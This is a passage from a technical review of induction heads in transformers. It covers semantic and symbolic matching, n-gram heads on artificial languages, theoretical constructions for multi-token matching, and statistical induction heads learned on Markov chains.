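The clearest evidence of loose matching comes from a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) introduced a tool for inspecting attention heads and used it to study one that is active in rhyming poetry. At the end of "gleam", this head attends to the line break that followed "dream" in an earlier line. "Gleam" had not appeared before, so an exact match was impossible.

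To find out why the head attended there, the researchers split its attention score into contributions from pairs of features, which are internal signals for recognisable properties of the text. In an exact induction head, the query would represent "the current token is X" and the key "the token before this one was X". Here, the query represents a line ending in an "ee" sound, and the key represents a line break after an "ee" sound. The QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, therefore matches sounds rather than exact tokens, while the OV circuit copies the line break literally, as in an ordinary induction head.

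Luger and colleagues also report heads that match words across languages, antonyms, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first items of two lists. Exact copying was common among induction heads in early layers, and looser matching was common in the middle layers. Their induction score counts only exact matches, so it does not track looser matching. But they describe the features in detail for only one example, and this analysis does not measure how much removing the head would worsen the model's predictions.

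### Matching roles in an abstract rule

A harder test removes any similarity between the words. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters sequences that followed one of two rules. The third item repeats the first under ABA, as in "cat, dog, cat", and the second under ABB. Each prompt contained two complete examples and the first two items of a third, all made from different, randomly chosen tokens. The model completed the third sequence correctly in 95% of prompts.

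The researchers found three groups of heads that work in sequence:

1. Symbol abstraction heads compare the items within each example and mark the last one as an A or a B.
2. Symbolic induction heads attend from the end of the prompt to the last items of the earlier examples, and predict whether an A or a B comes next.
3. Retrieval heads fetch the token that fills that role in the unfinished example.

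To test whether symbolic induction heads carry a role rather than a word, the team used pairs of prompts with the same answer. An ABA prompt ending in "sun, cup" and an ABB prompt ending in "cup, sun" both have the answer "sun". Moving a head's output from the ABB prompt to the ABA prompt would change nothing if that output carried the word "sun". If it carried the role B, the model should switch to "cup", which is the B in the ABA prompt. Moving the outputs of a small set of heads in the middle layers pushed the model towards "cup".

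Removing the highest-scoring heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to almost zero. This was an easy comparison, though, because the control ablations removed the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers. The roles were also not perfectly abstract, since the heads' outputs still contained some information about the particular tokens.

Symbolic induction heads are mostly different from ordinary induction heads. Their scores hardly correlated with prefix matching (r = 0.13), but correlated strongly with function-vector scores (r = 0.82). Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same, and that a function vector may result from induction over abstract roles. But they calculated both scores on the same two rules, so the correlation could be weaker across a wider range of tasks.

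A model can also apply these rules without symbolic induction heads. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on a version of the task with one complete example. The models formed symbol abstraction heads but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. They kept the two items of the unfinished example in separate parts of the residual stream, and the rule determined which one moved into the part that controls the output. Even a network with no attention learned the task. When the researchers replaced its internal signal for one rule with the signal for the other, it always switched its answer. Li and Webb suggest that symbolic induction heads may form only when the rules are more varied. Until someone tests this, good performance on an abstract rule is weak evidence that a model uses induction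 to apply it.

### When the format of the prompt changes

If a head represents the idea of "opposite", its output should be similar whether the examples are open questions in English, open questions in French or multiple-choice questions. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested this for seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms and cause and effect, in four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

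Function vectors from open questions were nearly orthogonal to those from multiple-choice questions about the same relation. The researchers then selected a second set of heads, whose outputs were similar for the same relation regardless of format, and added these outputs together to make "concept vectors". These heads are not the concept heads of Feucht and colleagues, who selected theirs for copying words. The top 20 function-vector heads and the top 20 concept-vector heads had between zero and four heads in common, depending on the model.

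Concept vectors vary less with format partly because the researchers chose the heads for that property. A steering test provides more independent evidence. The prompt mixed antonym pairs with English–French translations and ended with "salty". Left alone, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters gave a probability of 49% to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The researchers then added an antonym vector from each format. These are the tokens whose probability rose most, with the increase in percentage points:

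| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English questions | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French questions | "su", a French word piece (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector therefore carries the answer's expected form along with the relation. Concept vectors are more stable, but they had almost no effect on prompts without examples, so they seem to strengthen a relation that is already present more than they introduce one. The heads that cause the answer stay much the same across formats, though their output changes. When Opiełka and colleagues moved activations from one format to another, they again identified the function-vector heads and not the concept-vector heads.

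The experiment does not test loose matching directly, because it examines what heads output rather than how they compare earlier cases with the present one. But it is some evidence against the idea that a model answers few-shot questions mainly through one abstract representation of the task that works in any format.

### One mechanism or a family resemblance?

The best argument for a single mechanism is that the original circuit doesn't have to match token identities. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the same head could copy exactly when it reads token identities and behave more abstractly when it reads the output of earlier layers, where an English word and its French translation may have similar vectors. The rhyming head fits this account closely because it differs from the exact case only in the feature it matches.

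*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) extends the idea to functions, using prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3. It describes ordinary induction as inferring a constant, "output B", and the circuit it reports as inferring a function, "add one".

These extensions arguably share a family resemblance, since they fit the same general description but involve different components. Concept heads and token heads are largely different heads, and removing one kind can leave the other working. Symbolic induction heads predict a role, which other heads must turn into a token. Semantic induction heads don't need an earlier case of the pattern. Even a head that passes the test on random tokens may do something else in ordinary text. *some common confusion about induction heads* describes four heads in GPT-2 that score in the top 10% for both prefix matching and copying.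 In sentences that repeat a name, two of them help the model detect the repetition, and the other two copy the name that should come next. Heads also differ in how they copy exact tokens. Saanum (2025) found that when a token has had several different successors in the prompt, some heads in a Qwen model attend to the first successor and others to the latest.

The single-mechanism reading is convincing for heads that match loosely and copy exactly, such as the rhyming head. For concept and symbolic induction heads, "induction" describes the result better than the mechanism. The 2022 hypothesis that induction heads produce most in-context learning depends on the broad meaning of the term, but most of the evidence from ablation and training concerns heads that researchers identified using the narrow one.

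## How did n-gram heads extend the circuit to longer contexts?

N-gram heads require several tokens in a row to match. Suppose a text contains "in San Antonio" and "near San Francisco" and now reads "in San". A head that matches only "San" finds both earlier occurrences, and the match gives no basis for favoring "Antonio" over "Francisco". A head that matches "in San" attends only to "Antonio". N-gram heads therefore match more strictly than single-token heads, whereas heads that match meanings do so more loosely.

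Ekin Akyürek and colleagues at MIT introduced the name "n-gram heads" in *In-Context Language Learning*. They found these heads in small transformers they had trained on artificial languages, then built similar heads into other models by hand.

### Continuing strings from an unknown automaton

A probabilistic finite automaton generates strings by moving between states along arrows, each labeled with a symbol. At every step, it follows one of the arrows leaving its current state and outputs that arrow's symbol. In this study, each automaton had 4 to 12 states and an alphabet of 4 to 18 symbols. Each state had one to four outgoing arrows, all equally likely to be followed.

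Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one automaton, with a separator between them. The strings were 1 to 50 symbols long, and prompts averaged about 382 symbols. The model had to predict every next symbol. The test automata did not appear in training, so the model had to learn each new language from the prompt.

The next symbol depends on the automaton's state, which is not in the model's input. Recent symbols narrow down the state but may not determine it. For example, "n h" might lead to a state that allows only "a" or "b" in one part of the automaton, and to a state that allows only "c" in another. A model that counts what followed "n h" would mix the two cases, while one that tracks the state would separate them. The task can therefore help distinguish counting from inferring the process that generated the strings.

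Akyürek and colleagues compared ten architectures, and transformers learned the task best. Most of the others did worse than plain n-gram counting unless they had a lot of training data. The architectures differed much less on associative recall, a simpler task in which the model looks up the value paired with a key. No architecture did well with a single layer.

### Stacking two previous-token heads

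The researchers plotted the attention weights of an eight-layer transformer with one head per layer. The heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to the previous token. On a sequence of the form A B C ... A B, the head in layer 5 attended to C.

Two previous-token heads in a row can produce this match because the second copies what the first has already written. The table shows what each position could hold if each head copies everything from the previous position.

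| Position | Token | Record after layer 2 | Record after layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | none |
| 2 | B | A one back | A one back |
| 3 | C | B one back | B one back, A two back |
| ... | ... | ... | ... |
| 10 | B | A one back | A one back, and the token before it |

In layer 3, position 3 reads from position 2, which by then holds its own token and the record of A. The layer-5 head can then compare the current token, B, and its predecessor, A, with the two records at position 3. Both match, so the head attends there and copies C. Without the second previous-token head, position 3 would have no record of A, and the layer-5 head could match only B.

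In the sequence the researchers show, the most recent symbols are "n h", and the layer-5 head attends to every symbol that followed an earlier "n h". It does not favour symbols that the automaton produced from its current state. This is what one would expect from counting, but the researchers judged the pattern by eye and did not report how often it held across the test set.

### Probes and output comparisons

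Attention weights show only which positions a head takes information from, so the researchers also looked for n-gram statistics in the models' internal vectors. They trained probes, which are small separate networks that predict a quantity from a model's vectors. Given the vector at one position and a candidate symbol, a probe was trained to estimate how often that symbol had followed the current context.

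Probes recovered the frequencies of two- and three-symbol sequences much more accurately from transformers than from other architectures, but transformers had no clear advantage for raw counts. This is consistent with an attention head that averages over all matching positions. The average is the same whether "a" followed 2 of 4 matches or 20 of 40, so the head's output preserves the proportion but not the total.

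Probes were also more accurate with transformers' vectors at detecting whether two positions shared an automaton state. Recent symbols carry a lot of information about the state, so a probe could succeed using n-gram information alone, which could explain the apparent conflict with the attention pattern. More generally, a probe can find information that the model never uses.

The third kind of evidence is the models' predictions. Total variation distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are by taking half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. If the automaton allows "a" and "b" with probability 0.5 each, and a model predicts 0.7 for "a", 0.2 for "b" and 0.1 for "c", the distance is (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.3.

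The researchers compared each transformer's predictions with those of several other predictors. One was a learned reweighting of n-grams. It receives only the frequencies of next symbols after the last symbol, after the last two, and overall, and a small network learns how to combine them. These are the average distances over the first 100 symbols:

| Transformer | 2-gram model (order 1) | 3-gram model (order 2) | Learned reweighting | True language |
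|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| 4 layers | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 8 layers | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 12 layers | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The shallower transformers predict more like an order-1 counter and the deeper ones more like an order-2 counter, which fits the idea that longer matches take more layers. The learned reweighting comes closest to the deep models. Its distance from the 12-layer transformer is 0.16, not much more than the 0.11 that *In-Context Language Learning* reports between that transformer and copies trained with different random seeds.

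The distance of 0.36 from the true language is weaker evidence than it looks. A sample of at most 100 symbols doesn't fully identify the automaton, so even an ideal predictor's predictions would differ from the truth. The fairest test would compare the transformer with that ideal predictor, but no one knows an efficient way to compute it. The researchers instead used the Baum–Welch algorithm, which tries to reconstruct the automaton from the strings. The 12-layer transformer's distance from it was 0.31. The transformer therefore probably doesn't infer states this way, but a better method might match it more closely.

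The task is also not ideal for showing that a model counts. Since all the arrows leaving a state are equally likely, knowing which symbols have followed a context is almost as useful as knowing how often each did. A version of the reweighting model that received only information about which symbols had followed, without their counts, still came within 0.18 of the 12-layer transformer. Random Markov chains with unequal probabilities are a better test of whether a model uses the counts.

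### What ablation could add

Akyürek and colleagues did not ablate the heads they found. They acknowledge that attention maps, probes and output comparisons all have limitations, but argue that the three support the same conclusion. However, all three would give much the same results if the layer-5 head matched pairs of symbols while other parts of the model did most of the predicting.

Ablations could test the proposed circuit. If a researcher removed the layer-3 head, the layer-5 head should attend to every token that had followed B, regardless of what came before B, and the model's outputs should become less like the 3-gram model's and more like the 2-gram model's. Removing the layer-5 head should make the outputs less like those of either n-gram model.

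*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind on language models trained on ordinary text. Its sequences consist of chunks that contain the same random tokens in different orders, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a". The token after "c" is "a" in the second chunk and "b" in the third, so the model has to use earlier tokens to choose between them.

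In every model the researchers tested, some induction heads in later layers learned to attend to the successor from the right kind of chunk, while those in earlier layers attended to successors indiscriminately. The same contrast appeared in a sentence about San Antonio and San Francisco. Removing all the induction heads reduced the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to chance on the chunk sequences and made the 3-billion-parameter version much worse. Removing the same number of other heads did little harm.

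Saanum and colleagues then removed a single previous-token head from the 1.5-billion-parameter model and examined the effect on an induction head in the next layer. The induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost its preference for the occurrence in the right context. If the removed head had supplied only the identity of the preceding token, the induction head should have had trouble finding successors at all. The result suggests that other heads supplied that information and that the removed head passed on tokens from further back, as the layer-3 head does in the proposed circuit. The earlier study lacked this intervention, but Saanum and colleagues report it for only one pair of heads.

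Longer matches also matter in ordinary prose. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from four novels. Of these, 107 attended more to positions where a single token matched, and in 101 of them this attention grew by at least half as the match lengthened. But match length is at best a partial explanation of where heads copy from. Oskin compared a group of heads whose copying best predicted the next token with a rule that always chooses the earlier occurrence with the longest match. The heads and the rule chose the same occurrence only about half the time. In about a tenth of cases, the heads chose differently and were right, usually by copying from a place where the preceding tokens did not match at all.

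### Building the heads in by hand

If transformers learn artificial languages so well because of n-gram heads, adding such heads to other architectures should bring their performance closer to that of transformers. Akyürek and colleagues tried this with hard-wired heads, which attend by a fixed rule instead of learning where to attend. Each head finds every earlier place where the last n tokens occurred and takes an equal-weight average of the vectors at the positions that came next. It learns only two matrices, one to transform this average and one to transform the current position's own vector.

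The paper gives the rule as a formula. A head at position i attends to an earlier position j if

x_{i−k} = x_{j−k−1} for every k from 1 to n.

The formula as printed is off by one. In the sequence X A B C Y A B with n = 2, the current position is 7, and the head should attend to C at position 4. For k = 1, the formula compares position 6 with position 2, and both are A. For k = 2, it compares position 5 with position 1, which are Y and X, so the match fails. It never checks the current token, B. Letting k run from 0 to n − 1 corrects the error, because the formula then compares position 7 with position 3 (both B) and position 6 with position 2 (both A). The code in the paper's appendix, which the researchers used in their experiments, matches the current token, so the mistake does not affect the results.

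The researchers added hard-wired heads to RetNet and GLA, two architectures that replace standard attention with a mechanism that uses less computation and keeps a running summary of the text. Accuracy here means how often the model's top choice is a symbol that the automaton allows.

| Model | Distance from true language | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 0.392 | 80.0% |
| RetNet with order-1 heads | 0.310 | 81.4% |
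| RetNet with orders 1 and 2 | 0.229 | 92.5% |
| RetNet with orders 1, 2 and 3 | 0.217 | 94.0% |
| GLA | 0.624 | 52.6% |
| GLA with order-1 heads | 0.302 | 81.9% |
| GLA with orders 1 and 2 | 0.211 | 92.9% |
| GLA with orders 1, 2 and 3 | 0.207 | 94.6% |
| Transformer | 0.203 | 92.6% |

GLA gets most of its improvement from an ordinary induction head, which has order 1, while RetNet improves more when order 2 is added. With both orders, the two models roughly match the transformer. This shows that n-gram matching is enough to close the gap, but it does not prove that the transformer's advantage comes from n-gram matching.

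In the next experiment, the researchers trained models with 340 million parameters on 7 billion tokens of natural text, with and without hard-wired heads. They report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, so lower is better.

| Model | Without n-gram heads | With orders 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 16.55 | 15.86 |
| GLA | 15.65 | 15.24 |
| Transformer | 16.96 | 15.82 |

The transformer improved most, by 6.7%, or about 0.07 nats per token. This is surprising because a transformer can learn such heads by itself. Akyürek and colleagues conclude that models of this size are not good at learning them from ordinary text. It is also possible that 7 billion tokens is a short training run and the built-in heads mainly sped up learning. Experiments with longer training or larger models would help decide between these explanations, but the researchers left them for future work.

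The change also made the models deeper, because in two places a sequence of three small n-gram blocks replaced one ordinary layer with the same number of parameters. To check whether the additional blocks explained GLA's gain, the researchers used order-1 heads in all of them. Perplexity then fell by only 0.11, compared with 0.41 with orders 1, 2 and 3. The longer matches therefore produced most of GLA's improvement. The paper does not report the same check for the transformer.

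### N-gram heads in reinforcement learning

In *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024) applied the hard-wired heads to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. They started from Algorithm Distillation, which trains a transformer on records of other agents gradually learning many tasks. The transformer can then improve at a new task as its own attempts accumulate in the prompt.

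In one of their environments, Dark Room, an agent must find an invisible goal on a 9-by-9 grid. The n-gram layer looks for earlier points where the agent was in the same situation. For environments with camera images, the researchers converted each image into a 4-by-4 grid of codes and counted two images as matching only if all 16 codes agreed.

N-gram heads made training less sensitive to its settings. When the researchers tried random values for settings such as the learning rate, they found a good combination for Dark Room in just over 20 attempts with n-gram heads, compared with more than 400 for the ordinary model. In a harder environment, where the agent must find a key and then a door, they trained on only 100 tasks. The model with n-gram heads came close to the best possible performance on new tasks, but the ordinary model did not.

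Zisman and colleagues also report that their method needs 27 times less data than the original. They used 7.5 million steps (750 × 200 × 50). For the original method, they calculated 204.8 million steps (2,048 × 2,000 × 50) from the published numbers of tasks and episodes and the maximum episode length. This figure is too high if some episodes ended early, and the original researchers may not have needed all the data they used, so the comparison on the same 100 tasks is better evidence.

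These experiments support built-in matching in general more than they support longer matching. In one image-based environment, models with heads of order 1 scored 0.74. Adding order 2 gave 0.71, and adding order 3 as well gave 0.76, but the differences were not significant. One observation may already identify the agent's situation well enough that earlier ones add little. As a control, the researchers shuffled the matches so that the head attended to the wrong places. The model then did no better than one with no n-gram head (0.51 and 0.52), so the benefit does not come merely from the extra layer.

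### What it costs to match k tokens

A hard-wired head can look up any number of tokens directly, but a transformer that learns to match k tokens has to gather them first. The current position needs a summary of the last k tokens, including its own, and every earlier position needs a summary of the k tokens before it. The head can then attend to the earlier positions whose summary matches the current one.

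The most direct solution uses k heads in the first layer. One copies the token one position back, another the token two back, and so on. A single head in the second layer scores each earlier position by how many of the k tokens match. Multiplying the scores by a large factor concentrates almost all the attention on complete matches. With a smaller factor, partial matches keep some weight, which D'Angelo and colleagues relate to smoothing. Edelman and colleagues trained models with three heads in each layer to predict order-2 sequences.

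More layers can take the place of more heads. *Transformers on Markov Data*, by Nived Rajaraman and colleagues, describes a construction with one head per layer in which the number of tokens that each position covers doubles every time:

1. The first layer copies the token one position back, so each position covers two tokens.
2. The second layer copies from two positions back, where there is already information about two tokens. Each position now covers four.
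3. The third layer copies from four positions back, and each position covers eight.

A position that covers eight tokens holds its own token and the seven before it, which is enough for order 7. One more layer does the matching, so the total is four layers. The paper gives the number of layers for order k as log₂(k + 1), rounded up. This formula seems to omit the matching layer, because it gives one layer for order 1, where the same paper uses two. The eight-layer model of Akyürek and colleagues used a less efficient version of this method. Its second previous-token head also looked only one position back, so the two heads together covered three tokens instead of four.

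### Fitting k tokens into one sum

Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that three layers with one head each are enough for any order, if the model has MLPs and layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales a vector to a fixed size.

One attention head can store the last k tokens as a weighted sum by giving different amounts of attention to different positions, with the weight doubling at each step back. For example, with two possible tokens, A and B, and k = 3, the most recent token has a weight of 1, the one before it 2 and the oldest 4. The weights are then added up separately for A and B. Written from oldest to most recent, A B A gives A a total of 4 + 1 = 5 and B a total of 2, or (5, 2). A A B gives (6, 1), and A A A gives (7, 0). Every string has a different pair of totals, because every number has only one binary representation.

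Comparing these sums directly by dot product does not work. The sum for A B A, (5, 2), has a dot product of 29 with itself but 35 with (7, 0), the sum for A A A. A head looking for A B A would therefore give A A A a higher score. Layer normalisation solves this by giving all the vectors the same length. If that length is 1, an exact match scores 1 and everything else scores less. A A A then scores 0.928, and the closest non-match, A A B, scores 0.977.

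In the three-layer construction, the first layer summarises the last k tokens, the second summarises the k tokens before the current one, and the third compares the summaries. *What One Cannot, Two Can*, by Chanakya Ekbote and colleagues, reduces this to two layers. Ekbote and colleagues first show that two heads in the first layer can compute the two summaries in parallel. They then remove one of these heads and use the MLP between the layers to compute the missing summary.

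This is possible because the two summaries differ by only two tokens. The construction uses powers of 3 as weights. Suppose the three preceding tokens are A B A and the current token is B. The weights, from oldest to most recent, are 27, 9 and 3, which gives A a total of 30 and B a total of 9. The two more recent weights add to 12, so only the oldest token can have a total of 27 or more. The MLP can identify that token with a threshold, subtract 27 from its total and add 1 to B's total for the current token. The result is 3 for A and 10 for B, which is the summary of B A B, the last three tokens including the current one.

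| Method for order k | Layers | Heads in the first layer | Needs MLPs and layer normalisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head for each earlier token | 2 | k | no |
| Doubling | 1 + log₂(k + 1), rounded up | 1 | no |
| Weighted sums | 3 | 1 | yes |
| Weighted sums, computed in parallel | 2 | 2 | yes |
| Weighted sums, one reconstructed by the MLP | 2 | 1 | yes |

A compact model needs at least two layers, since a one-layer model must grow with the length of the text. But as k grows, the largest weight in the weighted sums grows exponentially and different strings become harder to tell apart, so each parameter needs more bits. The two-layer construction also uses vectors of 6S + 3 numbers for a vocabulary of S tokens. For S = 50,257, that is 301,545 numbers, compared with 768 in the small language models that Elhage and colleagues studied. The construction is therefore much better suited to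 Markov chains with a few states than to natural language.

### Does training find these solutions?

These constructions show only what is possible. Ekbote and colleagues state explicitly that training may not find them.

What small models learn can depend on how long they are trained. According to Rajaraman and colleagues, earlier work by Edelman and colleagues reported that models with single attention heads did no better than bigram prediction. Rajaraman and colleagues trained for longer. With one head per layer, their two-layer models learned chains up to order 4, and their three-layer models learned chains of order 8, the highest they tried.

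They also proved limits for models without MLPs and layer normalisation. For instance, a two-layer model of this kind with one head per layer cannot match four or more tokens exactly. Their trained two-layer model did learn order 4, so the extra components probably helped. However, the proof assumes that attention in the early layers depends only on position. This was nearly true of the order-1 model they inspected, but at higher orders attention varied somewhat with the input. The limit also applies to a specific attention pattern, and a model might predict well without it.

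Ekbote and colleagues inspected a two-layer model with one head per layer that they had trained on order-3 chains, because low loss alone does not show which method a model has learned. In the first layer, attention increased from the most recent of the three preceding tokens to the oldest, then dropped to zero for earlier tokens, as the weighted sum requires. The second layer attended mostly to complete matches. Both patterns agree with the construction, but they do not show whether the MLP reconstructs the missing summary as the proof describes.

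Their mathematical result about training is much narrower than their result about what a transformer can represent. It covers only order 1, in a simplified model whose other components are already close to ideal. In this model, training first adjusts how much the first layer attends to each relative position, then, in a separate stage, how sharply the second layer focuses on matches. They leave a full account of training for higher orders to future work.

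## What do induction heads compute on random sequences?

When an n-gram head finds several matches, copying the token that followed them is sensible if it was the same each time, but can lead to a high loss if different tokens followed. Suppose A and B are equally likely to come next, and a head gives 99% probability to whichever followed the most recent match and 1% to the other. Its average loss will be 2.31 nats, compared with 0.69 nats for a predictor that gives each token 50%. In such cases the model should predict a distribution, which it has to estimate from the prompt.

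Edelman and colleagues train small transformers to make this estimate, using a new transition matrix for every 100-token training sequence. Most of their chains have two or three states. The main models have two attention layers with one head each, vectors of 16 numbers and no MLPs. They call the learned circuit a statistical induction head. It attends to all the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one, and it outputs estimated probabilities instead of copying a single token.

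### Deriving the best prediction

Each row of a matrix is drawn independently from a flat Dirichlet distribution, so every possible set of probabilities in the row is equally likely. With two states, a and b, the probability p that b follows a is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1.

A predictor that sees only the prompt does not know p. Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Markov to Laplace* that it minimizes its expected loss by predicting the average of all possible values of p, weighted by how well each value fits the prompt. If that average is m, assigning b probability q gives an expected loss of −m ln q − (1 − m) ln(1 − q), which is smallest at q = m.

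Take the prompt a b a b b a. The current symbol is a, and b followed both earlier occurrences of a. A chain with probability p produces two such transitions with probability p², so each value of p gets a weight of p². The weighted average is

∫ p × p² dp / ∫ p² dp = (1/4) / (1/3) = 3/4,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The best prediction therefore gives b a probability of 3/4 and a the remaining 1/4. The transitions out of b make no difference, because the rows are independent.

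The same calculation for any counts and any number of states k gives

probability of j after i = (count of i → j + 1) / (count of i + k).

The count of i excludes the final occurrence because its successor hasn't appeared yet. In the example, this again gives (2 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 3/4. Plain counting would give b a probability of 1, so the loss would be infinite if a came next. The added 1 is a form of smoothing, and it matters less as the counts grow. If b had followed a 200 times out of 200, the formula would give 201/202, or about 0.995.

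The amount to add to each count depends on the distribution from which the transition matrices are drawn. For a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α, the 1 becomes α and k becomes kα. Small values of α favour chains in which each state has only a few likely successors. With α = 0.1, the probability of b after the same six-symbol prompt is 2.1/2.2, or 0.95. A model that had learned the best rule for one collection of chains would therefore predict the wrong probabilities for a collection drawn with a different α.

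The add-one formula is slightly inexact for Edelman and colleagues' data because they draw the first state according to how much time the chain spends in each state. A prompt that begins with a is therefore weak evidence that the chain often visits a. Accounting for this lowers the probability of b in the example from 0.75 to about 0.72. An earlier version of the paper notes that the difference becomes negligible as the context grows.

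### How averaging turns copying into estimation

The researchers' online explanation of the work uses a sequence with three states. With the letters A, B and C for the states, it reads:

B A B B C A C B B A B B B B C

The current state is C. The first earlier C was followed by A and the second by B, so a head that copied the latest successor would predict B, and a head that copied the first would predict A.

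In the circuit that Edelman and colleagues construct, each position's vector has three blocks with one entry per state. The first block marks the position's own token, the second receives a copy of the previous token from the first layer, and the third holds the result. At the final C, the second-layer head attends to positions whose second block marks a C. The two matches, positions 6 and 8, score equally, so softmax gives each half the attention. Their values, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), average to (0.5, 0.5, 0). In general, entry j of the average is the count of i → j divided by the count of i. Dividing attention equally among the matches produces these frequencies, so the model needs no separate mechanism for counting.

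These are plain frequencies, without the added 1. To add it, a model would also need the number of matches, which averaging discards. The transformer's final step also takes logarithms of probabilities as scores, not frequencies. Edelman and colleagues suggest multiplying the frequencies by a constant and using the result as the scores, which they say can come close to the optimal loss. This also provides some smoothing. With two states and a multiplier of 2, a frequency of 1 becomes a probability of 0.88, and a frequency of 0.75 becomes 0.73. But a frequency of 1 gives 0.88 after either two matches or two hundred, when the best predictions are 0.75 and 0.995 respectively. Trained models can adjust for the amount of evidence in other ways, such as the soft matching that D'Angelo and colleagues analyse.

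### Three stages of training

Edelman and colleagues compared their models with three strategies. The first gives every state the same probability. The second uses how often each state has occurred in the prompt (unigram statistics), and the third uses the transitions from the current state (bigram statistics). For the three-state sequence above, they predict:

| Strategy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
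| Uniform | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| State frequencies | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Transition frequencies, with 1 added to each count | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The next state was A. The third strategy would have had a loss of 0.92 nats, compared with 1.10 for the uniform guess and 1.61 for the state frequencies. Using the state frequencies did worse than guessing uniformly here by chance, but it does better over many sequences.

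The researchers measured how close a model is to a strategy using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For distributions P and Q, this is the sum of P ln(P/Q) over all outcomes, which equals the extra average loss from predicting Q when outcomes follow P. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

At the start of training, the models' predictions were almost uniform. They soon resembled the state frequencies, then hardly improved for a long time. Then the loss dropped quickly again as the predictions moved from the state frequencies towards the transition frequencies. The attention patterns changed at the same time. The heads had spread their attention evenly, but by the end the first layer attended to the previous token and the second to tokens that had followed the current state. The researchers link the timing to an interaction between the layers, in which the first layer gets a useful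 training signal only once the second has begun to match tokens.

The stages occurred in the same order in ten runs with different random seeds, although the length of the plateau varied. Models with MLPs also went through the stages. One-layer models never did noticeably better than predicting from the state frequencies, even with about eight times as much training.

The pattern also held for chains with eight states, but the researchers had to lengthen the sequences to 200 tokens to make the middle stage visible. The number of transitions to estimate grows with the square of the number of states. Random chains with many states also tend to visit each state about equally often, which makes the first two strategies harder to tell apart.

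Edelman and colleagues' evidence for the circuit consists of attention patterns and matching predictions, because they did not ablate any heads. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, intervened on a two-layer transformer with MLPs, using chains of ten states. They cut one connection between components at a time, replacing the vector it carried with an average over many sequences, and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

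In the middle stage, the first attention layer averaged over nearly the whole sequence, and the first MLP turned this average into a prediction that barely depended on the current state. The model reached the last stage only when its training data included enough different chains. In that stage, the important connections formed a statistical induction head, although much of the information passed through the first MLP, which the proposed circuit does not require. Models restricted to the traced circuits, with minor changes, kept much of their performance, which supports the proposed circuit.

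### Does the middle stage delay the last one?

Learning state frequencies might help a model on its way to learning transitions, or it might hold the model back. Edelman and colleagues tested this by changing the chains in the training data. In a doubly stochastic chain, every column of the transition matrix adds up to 1, as every row does, and the chain spends the same share of its time in each state. For example:

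| | Next is A | Next is B |
|---|---|---|
| Now in A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Now in B | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Here the state frequencies approach one half each, so predicting from them gives a loss of 0.69 nats, no better than guessing. A predictor that knows the transitions has an average loss of 0.33 nats. At the other extreme, all rows of the transition matrix are the same, so the next state doesn't depend on the current one and a predictor only needs to learn the state frequencies.

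Models that trained only on doubly stochastic chains learned much faster. They did not plateau at predictions based on state frequencies, and their final attention patterns showed an induction head. They also did well on ordinary random chains, which they had not seen in training.

The faster learning could simply mean that doubly stochastic chains are better training data. The researchers therefore gave a second group of models the same doubly stochastic sequences and mixed in extra sequences from chains with identical rows, which made up a quarter of the total. By the time both groups had seen a given number of doubly stochastic sequences, the second group had trained on a third more data overall. It still formed the induction head later, on average over ten random seeds. The extra data did have one benefit, because it led to a slightly lower final loss. (The paper describes these chains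 as having three states, and the online explanation says four.)

Edelman and colleagues conclude that the simpler solution is "a stumbling block, not a stepping stone". The experiment clearly shows that data rewarding the simpler strategy can delay the induction head. It gives less direct evidence about ordinary training, where the same sequences reward both strategies. A quarter of the second group's training data favoured averaging over all positions, which could slow the formation of a selective head even if passing through the middle stage were harmless. A more direct test would block the simpler strategy inside the model and leave the data unchanged.

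### Longer n-grams

Edelman and colleagues also trained models with three heads per layer on order-2 chains, with three states and 200 tokens per sequence. The models went through four stages, starting with uniform guesses and then using unigram, bigram and finally trigram statistics. Each new stage began with a sudden drop in the loss after a plateau, and the final loss was close to the best possible. In the first layer, one head attended to the previous token and another to the token before that.

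### Measuring the gap to the optimum

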